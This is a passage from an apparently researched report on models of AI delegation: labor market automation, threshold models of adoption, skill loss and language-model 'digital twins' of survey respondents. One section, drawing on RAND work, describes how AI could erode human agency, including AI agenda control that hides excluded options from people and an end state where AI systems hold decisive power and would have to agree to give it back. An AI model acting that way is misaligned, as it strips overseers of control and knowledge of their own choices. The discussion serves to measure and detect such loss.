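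Fofanah did not test AI costs below 70 percent of the wage. An AI that does a job for a tenth of the wage would make firms expand further, but it would also make every human worker worth replacing. The results don't show which effect would be larger, so they don't support a general rule that cheaper AI is safer for workers.

### Moving workers between occupations

All jobs in Fofanah's market are of one kind, and skill is a single number, so a dismissed bookkeeper can take any opening that requires no more skill than they have. Real workers mostly move to jobs related to their old ones. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent-based model built around this fact.

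Their model has 464 occupations. From American survey data for 2010 to 2017, they counted how many workers moved from each occupation to each other one. These counts form a network in which a strong link between two occupations means that many people have made that move. Each step of a run covers just under seven weeks. Some workers lose their jobs, some vacancies open, and each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy. The probability that a worker from occupation i applies to occupation j is

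q(i,j) = v(j) · A(i,j) / Σ v(k) · A(i,k)

Here v(j) is the number of vacancies in occupation j, A(i,j) is the strength of the link, and the sum runs over all occupations k. Each vacancy then goes to one of its applicants, chosen at random. A vacancy without applicants stays open.

The model represents automation as a change in the number of workers that employers want in each occupation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues based this change on a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated how likely it was that computers could do each of 702 occupations. If the estimate for an occupation is 0.72, the model gradually removes 72 percent of the hours worked in it over 30 years, with most of the change happening within 10 years. This is a strong simplification, because employers may still hire a person for a job that a computer could do, for reasons of cost or law. The model then shortens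 everyone's working hours so that the total number of jobs stays the same.

Unemployment still rises from 5.3 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent, then falls to slightly below where it started. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues let every worker apply for any job equally easily, unemployment rose only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent. More than half of the 1.4-point increase therefore comes from workers whose occupations don't match the vacancies.

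The effect on an occupation depends on its neighbors in the network as well as its own exposure to automation. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an estimated exposure of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks without work) rises by 21 percent among dispatchers and falls by 17 percent among pharmacy aides, who can move easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers and electricians face little automation, but their long-term unemployment rises because displaced workers from other occupations compete for their jobs. An assessment of delegation that covered only the people who used to do the task would miss this effect.

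Another model supports the idea that limited mobility causes mismatch. In *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026), fossil energy and mining accumulate surplus workers while low-carbon energy has vacancies it cannot fill. Both the surplus and the vacancies shrink when workers can move faster.

In Fofanah's model, unemployment depends mainly on how many positions firms create, and a person's previous occupation makes no difference. The mobility model assumes a constant total number of jobs, so all the extra unemployment comes from the difficulty of moving between occupations. If AI reduced the total number of jobs, the rise to 6.7 percent would be an underestimate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues confirmed that more workers lose their jobs in every occupation when total demand falls.

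The result also depends heavily on the forecast of what AI can do. With different estimates, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, total unemployment hardly changed. Those estimates spread the effects of machine learning more evenly over occupations, so fewer workers had to move.

### What the mobility model was checked against

The main check on the mobility model uses the Beveridge curve, a pattern in labor statistics in which unemployment is low when there are many vacancies and high when there are few. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues made total demand for labor rise and fall in a regular wave to represent booms and recessions. They then chose the parameters that brought the model closest to the US curve from 2008 to 2018.

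The model reproduced the curve, including the anticlockwise loop that the real curve makes over a recession and recovery, a detail that economists still debate. The loop forms because unemployment is higher in the recovery than it was in the recession at the same vacancy rate. Its direction is a useful test because the model could have got it wrong. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), a preprint by the same researchers, swapped the basic rates at which jobs end and vacancies open, and the loop ran clockwise.

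Still, they used the curve to set the parameters, so the match comes from calibration and is not an out-of-sample forecast. They say they may have overfitted the curve. When they set the two rates another way, the exact numbers for automation changed but the overall pattern did not. The preprint also reports a correlation of 0.97 between job changes in the model and in the survey. The survey's job changes are an input to the model, so this mostly confirms that the program moves workers as intended. A better test would be to predict how employment in each occupation changed in a past recession, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest using such data to calibrate the model.

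In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate three of the parameters more systematically: the rate at which jobs end, the rate at which vacancies open, and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. They used a neural network to infer the values from the model's output, as Wiese and colleagues did for national economies. The network gives a range of likely values for each parameter, whereas earlier methods for labor market models gave a single best guess.

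Lopes Alves and colleagues had no real series of employment, unemployment and vacancies by occupation, so they ran the model with the original parameters and treated its output as the data. The network recovered the original values, at least approximately. This shows that the method can work if the model is right, but not whether the model is right, because the test used data from the American labor market only as starting data.

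In a test on an artificial market with 10 occupations, the true parameter values fell in the middle of the estimated ranges too often. Lopes Alves and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, although it would normally mean that the ranges are too wide. Either way, the method does not yet give a trustworthy measure of how uncertain the parameters are. Records of individual job changes might narrow the ranges, but the records for the full set of occupations took up more memory than the researchers' server had.

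### A Beveridge curve from agents that act at random

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the Beveridge curve to check a very different simulation. AI-Work imitates an online freelancing platform on which all the workers are AI agents. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up the chance of income to train a skill. The platform ranks bids by price and by the agent's reputation for that kind of work, and better work improves that reputation.

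Before adding language models, Chiu and colleagues ran the market with agents that chose their actions at random. They varied the number of agents, the number of job types and how often jobs appeared. Unemployment and vacancies formed a Beveridge curve with an R² of 0.843, meaning the fitted curve explained 84 percent of the variation. The results also followed Okun's law, the pattern that output falls by about 2 percent when unemployment rises by one percentage point, but more loosely, with an R² of 0.436.

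The fit is good even though none of the agents was trying to get a job, and simple arithmetic explains most of it. Suppose 100 people each apply for one job at random, and each job with applicants goes to one of them. With 80 jobs, about 57 people are hired, leaving 43 unemployed and 23 jobs vacant. With 120 jobs, about 68 are hired, leaving 32 unemployed and 52 jobs vacant. Unemployment is lower when vacancies are higher, even though people choose where to apply at random. The curve appears whenever the number of jobs changes and applicants miss some of the openings. The mobility model fills jobs in a similar way, so its downward-sloping curve is weak evidence too, though the direction of its loop is better evidence.

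Chiu and colleagues call these comparisons "directional sanity checks" and say that AI-Work is not a predictive model of real labor markets. They also take the comparisons as a sign that the market is coherent enough for controlled experiments, but the checks give little support for this. In one experiment with language-model agents, average winning bids fell from 0.71 to 0.61 of the client's budget when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices. A check that used randomly acting agents cannot show whether language models respond to prices as real bidders would, because random agents don't respond to prices at all. The robustness tests give better support, since revealing prices lowered winning bids under every variant of the scoring, reputation and training rules tested. Chiu and colleagues also cite studies of human freelancers, in which open auctions push pay down in the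 same way.

### Why many mechanisms fit one pattern

Checks of this kind are standard practice. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A researcher picks known patterns (the Beveridge curve and Okun's law are common choices), builds a model, checks that its output shows them, and then changes a rule or parameter to study a policy.

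The last step is the weak point because different models can produce the same patterns, a problem called equifinality. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) notes that even a single model can match the patterns with several sets of parameters. The model may respond differently to a policy under each set. In financial markets, for example, prices make extreme moves more often than a normal distribution would predict, and calm and turbulent periods tend to cluster. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) lists models that reproduce such patterns with perfectly rational traders, with traders who switch between strategies, and with "zero-intelligence" traders who bid almost at random.

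The problem extends beyond economics. *Separating Macroecological Pattern and Process* (Blonder, Sloat and colleagues, 2014) compared how objects are spread over categories in ecological, economic and geological data, and found curves of the same general form in all three. When thousands of events are added up into an aggregate outcome, most of the differences between possible causes disappear. The remaining pattern often reflects constraints that all the models share, such as a limit of one job per person.

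Modelers can reasonably reply that a model should have to reproduce several patterns at once, an approach ecologists call pattern-oriented modeling. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* illustrates it with the rise and fall of small mammal populations. Many mechanisms can produce such cycles, but far fewer can also explain how the cycles change with weather, latitude and type of predator, and how the animals behave when crowded. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* makes a similar case for matching the behavior of individual traders as well as market totals, but notes that this reduces the number of possible mechanisms without narrowing them to one.

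For labor markets, this would mean checking a model against layoffs, new hires, moves between occupations and total unemployment together, so matching total unemployment alone would no longer be enough. The mobility model predicts that two occupations equally exposed to AI will fare differently if one has better links to growing occupations. Fofanah's model predicts that dismissals will stop as the cost of AI approaches the human wage, while the harm to employment grows. Researchers could look for both effects in employment records.

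The available data are inconsistent. *AI and jobs* cites evidence that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while studies in Denmark found effects below 1 percent. The American result fits Fofanah's account, in which AI takes many openings without anyone being dismissed. But with a higher elasticity of demand, the same model could produce an effect close to zero, as in Denmark. To test the model, researchers would first have to measure the elasticity in each country, put it into the model, and then compare the predicted drop in hiring with the real one.

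## Models of how delegation spreads through a population

In Fofanah's labor market model, a firm decides whether to hire an AI worker by comparing costs and applicants, without considering what other firms have done. Real decisions to delegate often depend on other people's decisions. A lawyer who would not let an AI draft contracts today might do so once half the firm does, because clients now expect the speed or because the practice no longer looks reckless.

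### A threshold for delegating

The simplest model of this dependence comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two options where a person's gains and losses depend on how many others have chosen each one. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also meant the model for strikes, voting and the adoption of innovations, and it fits delegation to AI equally well.

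In a simple threshold model, 100 people can each do a task themselves or hand it to an AI. Each person delegates once a certain number of others have done so, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 delegates first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 delegate.

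If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the first person still delegates, but everyone else needs at least two others to delegate first. The run ends with one person delegating and 99 doing the task themselves, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey of attitudes to AI would show no difference between the two populations, yet someone who saw only the outcomes would probably call the first enthusiastic and the second wary, which is the kind of inference Granovetter warns against.

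The general rule is

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people delegating at step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The run stops when F(r) = r.

Large jumps also occur with more realistic thresholds. Granovetter gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varied the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of participants rose slowly to about six. Just above that value, it jumped to nearly 100. Chance differences between groups drawn from the same population also affect the outcome. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 percent of them contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 percent contain exactly one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the groups therefore end with at most one participant.

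Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds perfectly. They gave each person a probability of acting instead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already acting, both in percent. The parameter m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko mostly used m = 0.2, which makes people deviate from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average. They also let people change their minds later. In the stalled population above, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one delegator would have a 45 percent chance of delegating at the next step, so the gap in thresholds would hardly matter.

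They tested this with normally distributed thresholds at Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds perfectly, a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. With a little randomness in people's decisions, all the groups of 100 reached full participation within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed about 10 steps, while groups of 10 remained hard to predict. The warning about near-identical populations therefore applies best to small groups, such as the partners of a law firm or the staff of a hospital ward. In a large population where everyone can see what everyone else is doing, enough people are likely to join by chance to keep participation spreading where it would otherwise stall.

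### Why sensible delegation can leave everyone worse off

Thresholds determine how many people end up delegating, but they contain no information about whether those people are better off. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to address that question. Hila distinguishes five strategies for using AI:

- *Reflective augmentation.* The user looks for objections to the AI's output and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons.
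- *Collaborative synthesis.* The user sets the goals, the AI offers ideas, and the two refine them over several rounds.
- *Supervisory verification.* The AI produces a draft, and the user checks its facts and sources before using it.
- *Selective offloading.* The user checks carefully when an error would be costly and delegates the rest.
- *Instrumental delegation.* The user accepts the output by default unless an error stands out.

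Users switch strategies as their trust in the AI changes, as they notice errors, and as checking becomes easier or harder. Hila expects people who want to understand a subject to end up delegating where it is safe and checking where the stakes are high. People who mainly want to produce a lot will settle on instrumental delegation, partly because fluent output hides the errors that might have changed their minds.

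Hila then scales these individual choices up to a society in three ways. The first adds them up, and Hila argues that their combined effect is likely to make collective problems worse. The second places users in a network where they influence one another. Seeing colleagues work faster pushes them toward delegation, while open discussion of acceptable use pushes them toward checking. The third adds institutions, whose audits, disclosure rules and penalties change how much users gain or lose from each strategy. Hila gives an equation for each but does not specify its functions, so none can produce a forecast.

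The argument that individually sensible choices add up to a bad outcome rests on the prisoner's dilemma. Two users each decide whether to use AI responsibly, checking its work when necessary, or to delegate for speed. Each does best by delegating while the other checks, second best if both check, third best if both delegate, and worst by checking while the other delegates. Delegating is the better choice whatever the other user does, so both delegate and end up worse off than if both had checked.

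That conclusion follows from the order of the payoffs, but the order is an assumption. If a doctor who passes on an AI's mistake is likely to be sued, checking may be the better choice even when nobody else checks. Hila also notes that cooperation can survive when the same people deal with each other repeatedly.

For lock-in, Hila adapts a formula by the economist Brian Arthur:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

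U is the benefit to each user when n people delegate. P is the quality of the results, C is the effort, and r is the gain from each additional person who works the same way, for example because their tools and habits fit together. Hila assumes that P eventually falls as n grows, because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them. People may keep delegating anyway because the effort is low and everyone else is doing it.

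An invented example with 100 users shows how much the outcome depends on r. Checking gives results of quality 0.9 for an effort of 1. Delegating takes half the effort, but the quality falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 as the number of delegators rises to 100. Each user who checks also gains r for every user who checks. The table gives the benefit to one user.

| Situation | r = 0.004 | r = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
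| Delegates while the rest check | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| Checks, as does everyone else | 1.30 | 2.40 |
| Delegates, as does everyone else | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Checks while the rest delegate | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With the smaller r, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and delegation spreads from any starting point. With the larger r, it is not, because a user surrounded by people who check does better by checking too. Delegation then takes over only if about a third of users already delegate. In both cases, a population that delegates is stuck with a worse outcome than it could have had.

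The remedies differ, however. In the first case, checking lasts only as long as rules or penalties make it worthwhile. In the second, a temporary rule could be enough, because once more than two-thirds of users check, the others gain by checking too. Hila describes lock-in as a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula allows both cases. Determining which one applies requires values for r and for the loss of quality, and Hila offers no data or simulation that could supply them.

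### A simulation of skill loss

Part of Hila's argument is that people who delegate lose the ability to judge the results. The simulation in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* contains explicit rules for this loss. The researchers built it in NetLogo, a widely used program for agent-based models. It has 1,000 agents with six skills each, measured from 0 to 1. An agent that does a task without AI improves each skill the task requires:

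gain = 0.05 · (1 − skill) · requirement

The formula for learning with AI is the same, except that 0.00105 replaces 0.05. An agent with a skill of 0.5 doing a task that requires 0.8 gains 0.02 by working alone and about 0.0004 with AI. Repeated reliance on AI also erodes skills, at a rate the researchers set between 0.002 and 0.004. Agents can't learn that fast with AI, so heavy delegation was almost bound to reduce their skills.

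The researchers compared agents that always used AI, agents that almost never used it, and agents that began by using it about half the time. They periodically switched the AI off to measure what the agents could do alone, and later made the tasks harder and less familiar. They ran each version of the simulation with 20 random seeds.

Agents that always delegated kept very little skill, and their output was exactly as good as the AI's. In one typical setting, agents that avoided AI kept the most skill, but their output was 26.5 percent worse than that of the better of human and AI working alone. The mixed group's shortfall was 2.8 percent, and removing skill loss reduced it only to 2.1 percent. The researchers tried 2,640 other combinations of settings, and human and AI together did not beat the better of the two in any of them.

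This result follows from how the researchers wrote the program. Whenever an agent uses AI, the output is roughly what the AI would have produced alone, so human skill can't improve it. When they added a term that let skill contribute, the combination did better in 556 of 1,215 runs. The simulation therefore can't show whether people and AI work well together in practice, because its result depends on whether that term is included.

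The measure of skill loss also has a weakness that matters for monitoring real delegation. It is the change in unaided performance from one test to the next, averaged over the end of each run, when the skills of the full delegators had probably already collapsed and had little further to fall. Their average change was −0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0039, which was barely distinguishable from the figures for the other groups. An employer who began testing staff years after introducing AI could make the same mistake and find no decline, so testing needs to start before delegation does.

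The researchers describe the simulation's validity as "structural and diagnostic rather than predictive". They designed it to check whether their measures can distinguish different kinds of AI use, and they do not present its numbers as estimates of how fast real people lose skills.

The simulation also leaves out how delegation spreads. An agent's use of AI depends on its assigned group and its own history, not on what other agents do. In Granovetter's model, people do influence one another, but delegating does not change them. A model described by MIT connects these two effects through shared knowledge. When AI gives good answers, people put less effort into learning, and the stock of common knowledge shrinks. In that model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and there can be a tipping point.

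### Measuring who decides

People can keep their skills and still lose control over decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organization, propose ways to measure that loss. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

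Consider a hiring committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a choice, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, AI can reduce human agency through three pathways:

- *Human disenfranchisement.* Fewer people take part in decisions. If automation eliminates two of the five seats, two people are enough to decide.
- *AI enfranchisement.* AI systems gain decision-making power. If they take over two of the five seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI.
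- *AI agenda control.* AI systems determine which options people see. If an AI picks three finalists from 40 applicants, any three committee members can still choose among the finalists, but no coalition can hire any of the other 37.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare the finalists with the full list of applicants. Counting the committee's votes would not reveal it, since all five voters are still human.

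The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the hiring example, this could be one AI system whose recommendation always prevails. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to undo this arrangement. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These claims about people and institutions need their own evidence.

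People can still be in control when there is only one minimal decisive coalition. A human jury that must reach a unanimous verdict, for example, has only one, the whole jury. Tracking who belongs to the coalition is therefore essential. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as military decisions, and regular checks on whether an organization could return decisions to people.

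For everyday monitoring, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret. If loan officers override 10 percent of recommendations one year and 2 percent the next, the AI may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading the files.

### The missing data on reliance

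Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) address this problem in *The social consequences of AI delegation* by defining AI delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than the person would otherwise have given it. Someone who asks a chatbot for background information is not necessarily delegating, but may be if they act on the answer. Hila's instrumental delegators fit this definition when the decision is consequential, while users who verify everything do not.

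Hardly anyone has measured delegation in this sense. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concluded in June 2026 that the evidence could not establish how widespread delegation is. They found that most studies of AI advice on health, law, money and personal matters had measured people's intentions, willingness to use AI, or self-reported use, and that few had observed whether people relied on AI in consequential decisions.

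The models therefore lack the data needed to calibrate them. Granovetter's model needs people's thresholds, Hila's needs the payoffs, and the NetLogo simulation needs real rates of learning and skill loss. RAND's measures also depend on how much people actually rely on AI, because a committee that approves every AI recommendation without reading it still formally counts as a human coalition.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence of how people behave when they can delegate. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review games in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when their members delegated to programmed agents, although most participants later said they would rather play themselves. In other experiments, delegation made dishonest behavior more likely. Short games can't show how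 many nurses or loan officers will stop checking an AI's work over several years. Han and colleagues also call for experiments that test the predictions and assumptions of evolutionary models of delegation.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest more direct measurements. Researchers could give people AI advice that conflicts with their own view or an expert's and record how often they follow it. They could also record how long people spend on a decision, whether they seek a second opinion, and whether they are willing to justify the choice in their own words. These measurements would help distinguish loan officers who agree with the AI from those who no longer think about the case.

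To predict how delegation spreads, researchers would also need to know when each person started delegating. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The predictions were worse than those of standard methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many almost perfectly accurate. Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

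The same test would be harder for AI, because AI keeps changing. If many offices start delegating in the same month, they may be copying one another, or they may all be reacting to a better model. Granovetter discusses a similar example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain. His model also assumes that thresholds stay the same long enough for the process to settle, but each new AI model could lower them. In the stalled population of 100, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would lead everyone to start delegating. Researchers could separate imitation from improvements in AI by comparing offices that received the same model on the same day but had different numbers of neighbors already delegating.

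## Language-model copies of real people

Nobody has measured people's thresholds for delegating to AI. A researcher could survey everyone or have a language model answer on their behalf. A digital twin is a language-model agent that imitates one real person. Its instructions contain what that person has told researchers, such as an interview transcript or survey answers. Twins usually answer without interacting with each other, so researchers can compare each answer with the real person's.

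### 1,052 Americans and their twins

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviewer asked about the person's life story and views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Whenever a twin had to answer a question, the program gave the whole transcript to the language model GPT-4o and told it to imitate that person.

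The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they did it all again, because people do not always repeat their own answers and a twin can hardly be expected to do better. Park and colleagues therefore scored the twins by normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's consistency with their own earlier answers

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins matched their participants' answers on 68.85 percent of 177 questions. When asked again, the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time, which gives the twins a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

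That score is less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing would get 27 percent of the answers right and score 0.33, and agents given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The two-hour interview therefore closed about half of the gap between those agents and a perfect score.

The twins did worse on the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. The twins' choices had a normalized correlation of 0.66 with the participants', and the twins' average error was no smaller than that of agents given only demographic facts.

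In late 2026, Park and colleagues released a revised version that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. With interviews alone, accuracy on the General Social Survey was 69.4 percent, almost the same as before, although the revised test leaves out 27 questions that resembled interview questions. Adding the participants' answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three points. Accuracy in the games did not improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview twins were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as guessing that everyone makes the average choice. The participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. On average, the twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. This is a serious weakness for studying delegation, where a simulation has to predict whether people will keep checking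 an AI's work when checking takes time or reduces their pay.

### Twins facing new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. Their twins were given real people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, finances and opinions. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from luxury goods to attitudes toward hiring algorithms.

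They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
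| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins based on hundreds of personal answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins based on 14 demographic facts. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average, so asking about ten people would have given an equally good estimate.

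Park and colleagues' results look much better than Peng and colleagues' partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compared many people's answers with their twins' on each question. Suppose most people rate one statement around 6 out of 7 and another around 2. A program that answers 6 and 2 for everyone will correlate well with nearly every individual, but it can't distinguish between any two of them. In a real case from the revised version of the Park study, agents given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits, but their average error was the same as if they had given everyone the average score.

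Park and colleagues also tested directly whether their twins resembled particular people. In a sample of 200 participants, twins based on both interviews and surveys gave the same answer as their own person 73 percent of the time, and the same answer as a simulation with no personal information 64 percent of the time. Agents given only demographic facts matched their own person 61 percent of the time and the simulation with no personal information 75 percent of the time. Rich personal data can therefore produce a twin that resembles a particular person, at least on General Social Survey questions.

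However, those questions suit the method. Park and colleagues estimate that the answer is stated directly in the interviews for about one question in ten and can be inferred from them for another four in ten. An interview about someone's life may contain nothing about how they would react if an algorithm screened their job application. The studies by Peng and colleagues are closer to that situation, so their lower figures are a better guide to what twins could add to a model of delegation.

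### Predicting the results of experiments

A researcher may be able to estimate the effect of an intervention by simulating one group that receives it and another that does not, then comparing their averages. This does not require a good twin of every individual.

Park and colleagues tried this with five published experiments, one of which asked whether people judge a harm differently when it seems intentional. Their human participants reproduced the original finding in four of the five, and the twins reproduced the same four. The twins' effect sizes correlated with the participants' at 0.98. One experiment had an effect ten times as large as any other, and without it the correlation calculated from the published figures falls to about 0.75. The revised version of the paper no longer contains such an extreme value and reports a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments are too few to make any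 of these figures precise.

The best evidence comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would respond to the material in each condition. The simulated differences between conditions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

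The final version of the study appeared in 2026 with slightly different totals (469 effects and 119,330 participants) and the same basic result. Correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have been repeating results from its training text. In 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once, correlations were lower but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

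However, the simulations systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a high correlation does not rule out. If three interventions change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins based on interviews and surveys overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and agents with only demographic facts by a factor of 8.2. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who trusted an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

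Other tests suggest where the predictions get worse. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 154 psychological experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The simulations reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, AI screening might put off older applicants more than younger ones. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a system on 276 field experiments, which observe behavior in real settings. The system was right 78 percent of the time, but it was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Since the experiments came from well-known economics publications, some of the results may have been in the language model's training data.

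A company could reasonably use simulations like these to choose which of several explanations of an AI system to test on its staff, but it should not use them to estimate how many employees the explanation will persuade. It should be especially careful about predicted differences between groups of employees.

### The right average with too little variation

A simulated population can match the average opinions of a real one but misrepresent how much people differ and how their characteristics relate to their opinions. In an early demonstration, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play people with various demographic and political characteristics and say how they felt about social and political groups. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*. The averages could match those of real surveys, but the answers varied much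 less. Nearly half of the regression coefficients, which describe how one variable changes with another, differed significantly from those in the human data. In a third of these cases the sign flipped, which could mean, for example, that older people appeared to trust a group more than younger people did when they actually trusted it less.

Later work with newer models and richer data has found the same problems. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the answers of agents given only demographic facts had 70 percent of the standard deviation of real people's answers. For agents given interviews and surveys, the figure was 87 percent. The agents' attitudes also followed political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among the demographic agents, and 0.38 among the agents with interviews and surveys. A simulated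 workforce of such agents would divide over AI along political lines much more sharply than a real one.

The same tendency can make groups look too different from one another and the people within each group too similar. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of a Pew Research Center study, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portray some answers as nearly universal. The same researchers' main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), adds that the errors are especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

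Errors for different groups can cancel out. If a simulation puts women's support for a policy ten points too high and men's ten points too low, the total will be about right. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four points of the population figures on common political questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results, but the results agree with Pew's.

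Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe the underlying problem as an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, for instance, GPT-4 chose the same popular numbers as people but rarely chose any others. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used language-model agents and found that fewer than half had checked how much the agents varied. Most of those that did found that the agents varied less than people.

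Researchers may overlook the problem because low variation can improve their scores. In the economic games, Park and colleagues got the smallest error, 0.24, from a language model they had trained on the participants' own responses. The error was small because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. A model like this may be useful for guessing what one unknown person will do, but it is of little use for simulating a population.

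### Why lost variation matters for tipping points

The spread of delegation can depend on a small number of unusual people, who are missing from a simulation with too little variation. Suppose the thresholds of a large company's employees follow a normal distribution with an average of 25 percent, as in Granovetter's example, and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A researcher has a language model estimate every employee's threshold. The average is exactly right, but the estimates vary too little, by the same proportions as the survey answers in the study by Park and colleagues.

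| Population | Standard deviation | Delegate without waiting for anyone | Delegate in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real employees | 13 | 2.7% | nearly 100% |
| Twins with 87% of the variation | 11.3 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
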